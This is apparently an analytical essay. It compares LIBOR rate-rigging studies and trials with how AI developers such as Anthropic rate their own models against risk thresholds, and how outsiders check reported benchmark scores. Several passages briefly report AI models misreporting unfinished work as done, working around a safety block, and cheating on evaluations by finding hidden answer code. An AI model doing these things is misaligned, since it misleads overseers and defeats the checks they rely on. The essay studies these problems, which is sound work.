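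Banks that seemed to gain from a high LIBOR submitted higher rates. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's exposure went with a submission 0.07 basis points higher. One bank's 0.07 would move the average by less than 0.01 basis points, but even that would be worth up to about €600,000 to a bank with as much at stake as Deutsche Bank had in September 2008. Evidence that banks adjusted their submissions to look creditworthy appeared only when they were under stress, which fits what happened at Barclays.

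These estimates are much smaller than Youle's eight basis points, but Gandhi and colleagues estimated how one bank's submission varied with its exposure, while Youle estimated the distortion of the published rate. Share prices are also a noisy indicator of a bank's contracts, and such noise usually makes a real link look weaker than it is. The two studies are good evidence that banks misreported for profit, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

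The link between exposure and submissions disappeared after 2010. Regulators stepped up their investigations in 2010 and 2011, and the press first reported them in March 2011. The method of calculating LIBOR didn't change until 2013, so a new formula can't explain the disappearance. The link had initially been stronger for the five banks that regulators later punished most severely, but it disappeared for all the banks, including those never punished. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the threat of punishment was an effective deterrent.

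That is probably right, but the timing is not clear-cut. The bunching Youle found had already disappeared at the one-basis-point window in the period beginning October 2009, though it remained at wider and narrower windows. Some of the improvement may have come as the crisis eased. Misreporting that had become rarer or more careful might also not show up in two years of noisy data.

By August 2017 nine banks had agreed to pay nearly $9 billion in penalties. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the five most heavily penalised banks had gained $4.15 billion in market value from their own misreporting and another $11.24 billion from other banks' misreporting. The penalties make misreporting look unprofitable in hindsight, but at the time there were no fixed penalties and banks had little reason to expect any.

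### Proving what a submitter believed

Statistical tests found patterns across thousands of submissions, but they could not prove that a particular submission was a lie. *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, a study of LIBOR and its euro equivalent, Euribor, found that honest variation between banks makes manipulation hard to detect. Hou and Skeie write that the evidence of intent came from internal messages.

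Even with the messages, Britain's Serious Fraud Office often failed to win convictions. It prosecuted 20 people. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. Tom Hayes, who had traded contracts tied to yen LIBOR in Tokyo for UBS and Citigroup, was the first to stand trial. A jury convicted him in 2015, and judges later cut his 14-year sentence to 11 years. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in 2019 in a case over Euribor.

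Hayes admitted that he had tried to get submitters to choose figures that suited him. He argued in his defence that on most days a bank could honestly submit any of a range of rates, and that he had only asked submitters to choose from one end of it. Leggatt accepts that there usually was a range. The submitter was estimating the price of a loan that the bank had not asked for, and might reasonably think it was "somewhere between 2.50% and 2.53%". The rules required a single number, but more than one number in the range could be an honest answer.

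The trial judge had told the jury that if a submitter took any account of the bank's trading, the figure could not be a genuine answer, even if the submitter would have sent the same figure anyway. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong and quashed both convictions. A submission is a statement of opinion, and it is false if the submitter does not hold that opinion. A motive to lie is evidence that the submitter lied, but it doesn't make the submission false, so a jury has to decide what the submitter believed.

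An American appeal court had used a different test in 2022, when it overturned the convictions of two men from Deutsche Bank, including the supervisor who had wanted the rate higher. It held that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate. Leggatt points out that a bank can always find someone willing to lend at more than the market rate, so under this test an inflated submission could never be false. The three approaches give different answers in simple cases.

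| What the submitter did | Trial judge | American appeal court | UK Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed 2.53% and sent it, but also considered a trader's position | False | Not false | Not false |
| Thought anything from 2.50% to 2.53% equally likely, and sent 2.53% to help a trader | False | Not false | A jury must decide |
| Believed 2.50% and sent 2.53% to help a trader | False | Not false | False |

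The Supreme Court's approach seems the most sensible of the three, but it is hard to apply because all three submitters send the same number. A jury needs evidence of what each submitter thought to tell them apart. The Barclays submitter who wrote that 91 was the right figure provided that evidence. If the only evidence is that a submitter was asked to "go low" and did, he or she might have been in any of the three positions.

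The court still thought there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes and Palombo. The Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial partly because both men had already served their sentences, according to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of the other five people whom juries had found guilty. Two days later it overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). Bittar had pleaded guilty, and a year earlier the Serious Fraud Office had considered his conviction safe.

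### Rates that are expensive to manipulate

Reformers wanted to base rates on transactions because opinions are hard to check. But traders can also distort these rates by trading at false prices. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, worked out how an administrator should weight transactions when some traders want to move the rate.

Suppose a benchmark rate is the simple average of the rates on ten three-month loans, and a trader will receive that rate for three months on $100 billion. The trader takes out one of the ten loans, borrowing $1 million at 10 basis points above the market rate, and pays $250 in extra interest. This raises the average by one basis point, which earns the trader $2.5 million. The benchmark's administrator should therefore give almost no weight to small transactions, because they cost so little to distort.

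If the administrator counted only loans of $500 million, the same trick would cost $125,000. That is still a small price for $2.5 million. In Duffie and Dworczak's model, an administrator can stop all manipulation only if

R ≤ n × γ × s

where R is the largest position that any trader has riding on the rate, n is the number of transactions, s is their average size, and γ is the cost of distorting a price, per dollar traded. If the only cost is the money lost on the bad trade, γ is 1. Ten loans of $500 million then give a right-hand side of $5 billion, far below the trader's $100 billion. LIBOR was in this position, because the contracts tied to it were vastly larger than the lending it was meant to measure. No system of weights can protect a rate like that completely.

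The best weights rise with the size of the transaction and then level off. If they kept rising, the traders with the most to gain could get more influence by making enormous trades. But when the weights level off, a trader could split one large transaction into several and collect the full weight for each. If the administrator can't prevent this, the best choice is to weight every transaction in proportion to its size, as many markets already do.

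Duffie and Dworczak also find that the administrator should usually tolerate some manipulation. In one of their examples, with ten traders, weights that stop all manipulation give an average squared error of 0.167. Slightly different weights reduce the error to 0.16, although one trader in five then manipulates. Stopping all manipulation requires weights that ignore too much of the information in small honest trades. If all the traders were honest, equal weights would give an error of 0.10, so most of the added error comes from having to guard against manipulation at all.

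These results depend on how the manipulator operates. Jarrow and Li (2022) modelled a large trader who deals in both the asset and the contracts tied to it, hiding these trades among everyone else's. In their model, weighting by size encourages manipulation and equal weights discourage it. An administrator therefore can't choose a formula without knowing who is likely to cheat and how.

The outlook is worse for rates based on opinion, because a bank can submit a false opinion without making a losing trade. This puts γ in the formula close to zero, and only the fear of discovery keeps it from being zero. This is why the 2013 reforms required each bank to name a person responsible for its submissions and to keep records for auditors.

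The reforms also delayed the publication of individual submissions by three months, as a compromise between publishing them immediately and keeping them secret. Secrecy would remove a bank's reason to make itself look healthy in its submissions, but it would also prevent outsiders from catching the bank helping its traders.

### Why banks wanted to leave

By 2017 the British regulator had no evidence of further wrongdoing, but many of the 20 banks on the LIBOR panels wanted to stop submitting rates. Bailey said the regulator had spent a lot of time persuading them to stay.

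A bank gained little by submitting estimates for LIBOR, because it could leave the panel and still use the rate in its contracts, as banks outside the panel did. Leaving also spared it the expense of staff and controls and the risk of having to defend its estimates in court. That risk was easy to imagine after nearly $9 billion in penalties, and a bank with hardly any loans to cite as evidence would struggle to defend even an honest estimate. Duffie and Dworczak note that regulatory penalties and the danger of private lawsuits were making banks reluctant to support such rates. The penalties that probably stopped the misreporting also gave honest banks a reason to leave.

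The regulator feared that if one bank left, others would follow. Each departure would make the rate less reliable and the remaining banks more conspicuous. A smaller panel would also be easier to manipulate. A bank that moves its figure by 4 basis points moves the rate by 0.5 basis points on a panel of 16, where eight submissions count. On a panel of eight, where four count, the same change moves the rate by 1 basis point and gains the bank twice as much.

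Departures could also create a selection effect, because the banks with the most doubts about their own estimates had the most reason to leave. If they had left, the remaining submissions might have looked more confident without being more accurate.

British and European law let the regulator compel banks to submit, but only for a limited time. Most of the people it consulted thought moving contracts to other rates would take four or five years, longer than it could compel any bank to stay. The regulator also preferred not to use these powers, and a bank forced to submit would have no better evidence for the rate it gave. Bailey instead asked all the banks to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021, after which the regulator would no longer persuade or compel any of them to submit.

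The deadline was partly meant to help LIBOR's users, many of whom used it mainly because everyone else did. People in Switzerland had known for some time that the TOIS interest rate would not survive, but they began serious work on replacing it only once it had an end date. Most LIBOR rates stopped at the end of 2021, and banks made their last dollar submissions in June 2023.

The rates that replaced LIBOR are based on actual overnight lending. Sterling contracts moved to SONIA, and American banks and regulators chose a rate based on overnight loans secured by government bonds. Central banks collect the data from everyone active in the market, so the rates don't depend on banks' judgement or on a panel that banks can leave.

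The new rates do not measure what a bank pays to borrow for months without collateral, which is still hard to observe. Bailey argued that many users had never needed to know this cost. Many investors held contracts tied to LIBOR only to bet on general interest rates or protect themselves against changes in them, and a company with a loan gained nothing from paying more interest when banks became riskier. The users of LIBOR therefore got rid of expert judgement by agreeing to use rates that measure something easier to observe.

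### What carries over to AI

None of these studies is about AI, so any comparison with developers who rate their own models is an inference. Still, the two cases seem alike in several ways. A developer has a stake in its own rating, as a bank did. If it finds that a model is below a capability threshold, it can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. The evidence will often support a range of ratings, so a developer can choose a convenient one without saying anything it disbelieves. An outsider who sees only the rating can't tell whether the developer chose it because it was convenient, just as nobody could tell from a submission of 2.53% what the submitter had thought.

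Pressure from rivals may similarly discourage AI developers from rating their own models as dangerous. The first developer to do so may look more reckless than competitors with equally capable models, and may have to delay a release when they don't. If developers are penalized for mistaken ratings but not for publishing none, they also have a reason to publish fewer, much as banks had a reason to leave the LIBOR panels.

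Other features of LIBOR have no counterpart in developers' ratings of their own models. No one averages developers' verdicts into a rate that decides payments, so developers gain nothing from moving a rating by a tiny amount, and ratings have no reason to bunch at the edge of the range that counts toward an average. When the verdict is yes or no, developers are most tempted to shade it near the threshold, where a small change of judgement changes the answer. Their motives are also more mixed, since a bank that cared about its reputation always wanted to report a low rate, but a developer may want its model to seem safe to regulators and powerful to customers.

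Detection would also have to work differently. Youle had almost 17,000 submissions for a single rate, while a developer makes only a handful of determinations a year, far too few for his kind of test. But outsiders can test a model if the developer gives them access, whereas nobody could inspect a loan that was never made. Such testing helps more with ratings of what a model can do now than with estimates of what a malicious novice would achieve with it, and there is no obvious equivalent of SONIA, a quantity that is easier to measure and would serve most users just as well.

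Regulators could show that Barclays had understated its borrowing costs by comparing the 5.50% its submitters believed was correct with the 5.30% the bank submitted. An AI developer could create a similar record by having the staff who test a model write down a dated verdict before anyone responsible for the release sees it. Managers could still overrule the verdict, but they would have to explain why.

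## How developers rate their own models against risk thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes how the company judges a model under its safety policy. Staff and outside experts test several versions of the model from different points in training. Specialists write up what the results mean for each capability threshold, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the testers, makes the final decision.

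Most of the recent argument concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which roughly means fitting two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, since hiring more people would also speed up the work. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, and it wants the threshold to give warning early in that process.

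### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic used to rely on "rule-out" tests, which a model that could do AI research would almost certainly pass. Failing them showed that a model was below the threshold, but passing showed very little, because a model may handle short, well-defined tasks and still be a poor researcher.

Mythos Preview reached the target score on nearly all of Anthropic's test tasks. It made a piece of low-level code run 399 times faster, on a task where Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of human work. It missed a 40-hour target only on a compiler-writing task, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and needed 90%. By June a newer model had reached 85%. Anthropic still publishes such scores for comparison but no longer uses them to determine risk.

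### Sixteen members of staff

Most of these tests were no longer useful by February 2026, when Anthropic published a Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. Anthropic concluded that these models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

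The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning below 50%. Eleven people chose it and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

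One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR thought it inaccurate to count a missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this among the significant problems with the original report. METR dropped it from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

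The wide range of probabilities covered by "unlikely" was a bigger problem. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 45%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was 1%. The survey therefore could not have supported a verdict of "very low", however people answered. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, but that would not have narrowed the range.

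METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up only the high answers biases the count downward even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that four of the 16 really think the chance is 50% or more, and that one of those four and three of the other 12 misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey then has six high answers, three of them mistaken. The follow-up corrects those three, but nobody contacts the person who gave a low answer by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four.

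The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the decision, and the table containing the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue and was more concerned about whether anyone can answer such questions accurately, because its own trial had found that developers badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

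METR also questioned whether the survey asked about the right thing. If AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, it would not have completely replaced anyone, but progress could be much faster. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, assuming that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was likely but noted that Anthropic had given no argument for it.

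METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had seen some private evidence from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic was probably right, but it reached its verdict before those months of use, which are one of the best reasons to believe it. This kind of evidence is also unavailable for a model that a developer doesn't release.

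METR's review was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic did not and asked for no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### Mythos Preview and a less confident verdict

In April 2026 Anthropic polled 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

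Counting first answers only, five of 16 people (31%) chose something other than "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance. The shares were similar, although Anthropic called the newer model a striking leap. Polls this small could easily miss a real change, and the wording may have differed. Staff may also have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher, much as one of the OECD's experts judged AI by a stricter standard the second time.

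The answers don't imply a small probability. Even if the other 13 people put the chance at zero, the average would be

(1 × 100% + 4 × 50%) / 18 ≈ 17%

This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, because replacing a beginner is much easier than replacing the whole research staff. But the survey question had worked as a rule-out test, since a model that can't replace even a beginner can't replace the whole staff. That argument gets weaker once some staff think the model can replace a beginner, and the survey starts to saturate as the tests did.

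Anthropic based its rating of Mythos Preview mainly on its staff's daily experience. They had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to being able to replace them, especially the senior staff. Anthropic called this an informed judgement whose basis is hard to show to outsiders. To partly address this, it published some of the model's failures. In one case, the model gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question about Anthropic's own software, when a single test would have settled it. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

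Staff ratings of their own company's model are good evidence of how well it does individual tasks, but poor evidence of whether it could do a colleague's whole job. Staff get quick feedback on the tasks they give the model, and much less on whole jobs because nobody gives it one to do.

Anthropic also had to explain an acceleration in its index of AI capability, which combines the results of hundreds of tests. With Mythos Preview included, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two. If AI had caused most of that acceleration, Mythos Preview's predecessors might already have crossed the threshold.

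Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that specific human discoveries explained the gains, with little help from AI. It regards this as its most direct evidence and also the hardest to publish, because the discoveries are commercially sensitive. It had also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found the contributions real but smaller than people first thought. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. The follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same flaw.

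Its final verdict was that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but it held this with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

In a separate survey, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four. (For three answers, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, so 2, 2 and 16 average 4 instead of 6.7.) Anthropic did not disclose the number of respondents or the exact question. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* also mentions a roughly fourfold gain, reported by 130 staff.

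Anthropic argues that a fourfold gain in individual productivity speeds up research by less than fourfold. Promising ideas still have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power that AI assistance does not supply. Returns to extra research effort also diminish. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of around 40-fold.

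Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, accepts the principle but disputes the size of the effect. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the gain has a precise meaning. It is fourfold if the company would be equally happy with no AI and a staff that did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and a third from larger training runs. If L is the gain in labour and computing power stays the same, then

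progress = ⅔ × Lᵃ + ⅓

where a measures how much research depends on labour as opposed to computing power. Redwood's best guess for a is 0.55, but it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Value of a | Progress if staff really are 4 times as fast | Gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7-fold |

A true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to its threshold if *a* has the middle value, and over it if *a* has the highest. Anthropic's 40-fold figure requires an *a* of about 0.25, just below the range Redwood considers plausible. Redwood adds that another group's public model puts the necessary gain at about eightfold.

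Redwood doesn't believe the gain was fourfold. With low confidence, it guesses the gain was about 1.55 times, which would make progress less than 1.2 times as fast. It thinks well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. If Redwood believed the fourfold figure, it would expect AI to fully automate coding in a little over a year instead of four years.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems from their figures. Staff may have been estimating how much AI speeds up their current work, which can be far more than it raises the value of what they produce. If so, staff could honestly report a fourfold gain when the true gain was 1.5-fold, and progress might double only once they reported a 40-fold gain. But Anthropic's calculation would then be a rule of thumb about its own survey, since estimating how progress depends on labour in economic terms requires the true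 gain.

Redwood asks developers to publish the exact survey question and how long respondents spent on it. It would rather they survey staff who understand the different meanings of productivity than an unbiased sample, while METR asked for a larger sample. Both preferences make sense, because better-informed respondents reduce bias and more respondents reduce noise.

Anthropic also argued that any acceleration of research before Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and so would not be direct evidence about the model under review. Redwood objects that if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

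The value of *a* matters more as the estimates grow. Anthropic staff later said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true by Redwood's definition of productivity, its formula would put progress at nearly three times the normal rate with an *a* of 0.55, which is well over the threshold. With the value of *a* that fits Anthropic's estimate, progress would be only about 1.6 times the normal rate, which is safely under it.

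### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic released its next leading model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for approved partners. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic decided that both were below the research threshold based on daily use and a steady trend.

This time Anthropic published some counts as well as examples. It used Claude to search 886 sessions of everyday work for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 sessions Claude had stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it had reported unfinished or unverified work as done, and in nine it had worked around a safety block. In one session it declared a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

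Counts of failures are better evidence than anecdotes, but Anthropic did not publish how often its human engineers make serious mistakes, so there is no baseline for comparison. A model could make embarrassing mistakes in 5% of sessions and still do most of a research team's work. A model can cross the threshold either by fully replacing a person or by speeding up research enough. Examples of failure are good evidence that a model cannot yet fully replace a person, but poor evidence about how much it speeds up research.

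Anthropic relied partly on its capability index to judge whether AI progress was accelerating. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is about a month's progress. At that rate, the two months between the models' system cards would normally add three points, and doubled progress would add six. The interval for Mythos 5 alone is eight points wide, so Anthropic could hardly have detected a doubling from a single new model. Anthropic says its other internal measures of acceleration were well short of a doubling, but it publishes few of them for competitive reasons.

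By August, Anthropic had built a test, CoBench, to replace some of the judgement. Models have to find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased internal model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

CoBench returns to a measured outcome, but its 85% mark is an expert rating. Nobody has seen a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers, so nobody knows what such a model would score. Mythos Preview also beat its successor, which is odd because Anthropic had left out the problems Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and that should have put it at a disadvantage.

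Anthropic again judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR later reviewed the same evidence and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that METR estimated, with many uncertainties, that internal models had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

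An estimate of about two can't show whether the true figure is above or below two. Anthropic nevertheless kept its verdict when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. By then the verdict had not changed since February, but the evidence behind it had moved from tests to surveys, then to daily impressions and private measures.

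### When the threshold itself moves

A developer can also change a verdict by rewording the threshold. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new, potentially far deadlier weapons. As worded in April 2026, the higher threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams that included experts. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this wording already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such people more productive in general. It judged Mythos Preview against a stricter reading and said it would probably revise the text.

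By June the threshold required a model to replace the scarce human expertise that is the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic found even this a close call for Mythos 5. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

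Anthropic still placed the model below the higher threshold, mainly because it produced few original ideas and tended to follow a user's plan even after noticing flaws in the plan. Nobody had tested the biological designs in a laboratory. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty".

The change in wording is defensible, because a threshold that ordinary productivity gains can cross is a poor measure of the risk from catastrophic weapons. Mowshowitz objects that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, since they commit in advance to resist convenient arguments later. Also, if a developer revises a threshold after seeing how its models perform, outsiders can't use its verdicts over time to judge how accurate its ratings have been. The developer could solve this by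 continuing to rate each new model under the old wording as well.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

Anthropic uses a different standard of proof for known weapons. It treats Mythos 5 as over the lower threshold, and applies the corresponding safeguards, unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. It does this because it finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training.

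OpenAI has done the same. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "high" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

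Google DeepMind's policy sets alert levels that a model should reach before it crosses a risk threshold. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards as a precaution while it continued its assessment. Outsiders learn more from an alert than from a plain yes or no, because alerts let the company distinguish a model it thinks is dangerous from one it can no longer show to be safe.

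Developers apply the precautionary rule only to some risks. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but if Anthropic had similar doubts about a biology test, it would treat the model as over the threshold.

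Anthropic did not apply the rule to automated research either. Its tests could no longer rule out that danger, and METR's tests could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, yet Anthropic kept its rating at "not crossed". It may have treated biology differently because precautions there are less burdensome. Anthropic can block dangerous biology requests or send them to a weaker model. For automated research, the safeguards it plans include ambitious new security projects and complete records of all critical AI development, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is far from finishing them. Slowing its own research would be an even greater burden. A developer may have good reason to demand stronger evidence before it accepts such burdens, but they also give it the strongest motive to find the evidence insufficient.

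### Scoring a precautionary verdict

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost a developer c, that leaving a dangerous model without them costs L, and that the probability that the model is over the threshold is p. Safeguards are wasted with probability 1 − p, and their absence does harm with probability p. Treating the model as over the threshold is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c < p × L, or p > c / (c + L)

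If L is 19 times c, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%, so a verdict in favor of acting means only that p is above 5%. If safeguards are so expensive that L is only three times c, the developer should wait until p reaches 25%. Two developers can therefore agree on p for the same model and give opposite verdicts because their ratios of L to c differ.

Suppose a developer treats 20 models as over the threshold, each with a 10% chance of being over it, and two of them are. Someone who reads the verdicts as predictions made with certainty will count 18 errors and calculate a Brier score of 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But the developer wasted 18c on unneeded safeguards, where c is the cost of safeguards for one model, while doing nothing would have led to two disasters costing 19c each, or 38c in total. If the developer had recorded its 10% estimate for each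 model, its Brier score would have been 0.09, the best possible for someone who could not tell the models apart.

The Active Site trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to exclude a large benefit. It therefore does not show that developers were wrong to treat models of that period as biologically dangerous, because they had claimed only that they could not exclude a large benefit.

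Scoring a developer's rating fairly therefore requires two numbers that developers seldom publish: the probability they gave that the model was over the threshold, and the probability at which they would act. The first can be checked for calibration, while the second is a choice about how much risk to accept, which people can criticise without data. Scoring also requires finding out later whether the model was over the threshold. Developers have little reason to check this once safeguards are in place, and Anthropic says it may then analyse the question in less detail. Developers could keep old models and retest them when better trials exist.

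Developers should also attach a probability to a verdict that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic has said several times that it is less confident than before that its models are below the research threshold. If it had instead reported that the probability of a model having crossed the threshold rose from 2% to 10% to 30%, readers could compare those figures with METR's estimate and with evidence from later models. "Less confident" could describe any of those figures, much as "unlikely" could mean different probabilities to the 16 members of staff.

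## Developers' reported results compared with outside measurement

Outsiders can check some of the results developers report by testing the models themselves. If the results differ, the developer and the outsider may have tested under different conditions, one may have published only its better results, or one may have made a mistake. A reader who assumes the wrong reason may accuse an honest developer of lying, or trust a score that was high by luck and selected from many.

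### A 25% that became 10%

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, who led the company's research, said o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best earlier score was 2%. Epoch AI, which built the test, ran o3 after its release and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

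Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, and suggests several reasons for the difference between their results. OpenAI may have given the model better software, let it use more computing power on each problem, or used different problems. Epoch used a version of the test with 290 problems, and an earlier version had 180.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap between the scores of 25% and 10%. A score of 25% on the first 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 includes those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new problems would have scored 15.5%.

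Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the model itself. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI on abstract puzzles, ran both versions of o3 on the same test, ARC-AGI-1, and reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Computing setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | Low | 76% |
| December preview | High | 88% |
| April release | Low | 41% |
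| April release | Medium | 53% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it could not use as much computing power as the preview had. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The 25% score on FrontierMath was therefore probably accurate for a system that customers never got.

OpenAI's choice of figure made the gap look larger. Its December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%.

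ARC Prize had trouble scoring the released o3 at its highest setting because the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles, so counting the missing answers as wrong would lower its score to about 30%. ARC Prize left both figures off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first were also the easier ones.

### How much help the model gets

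In 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's software kept it and summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

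The difference in software accounts for only part of this fivefold gap. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that changing the software raised Sol's score on the same public questions from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. The remaining factor of 1.7 presumably comes from the official test using different questions.

OpenAI reasonably argues that customers use a model together with the software around it. But its comparison with Opus 5 was unfair, because Opus 5 was tested with the official software and might also have done better with its own developer's software.

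Outside testers have to make similar choices. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
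| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as failure probably understates it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR considered none of the figures reliable, so it used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The same day, OpenAI announced a record score of 88.8 for Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The record is compatible with METR's failed measurement because the two came from different tasks and rules.

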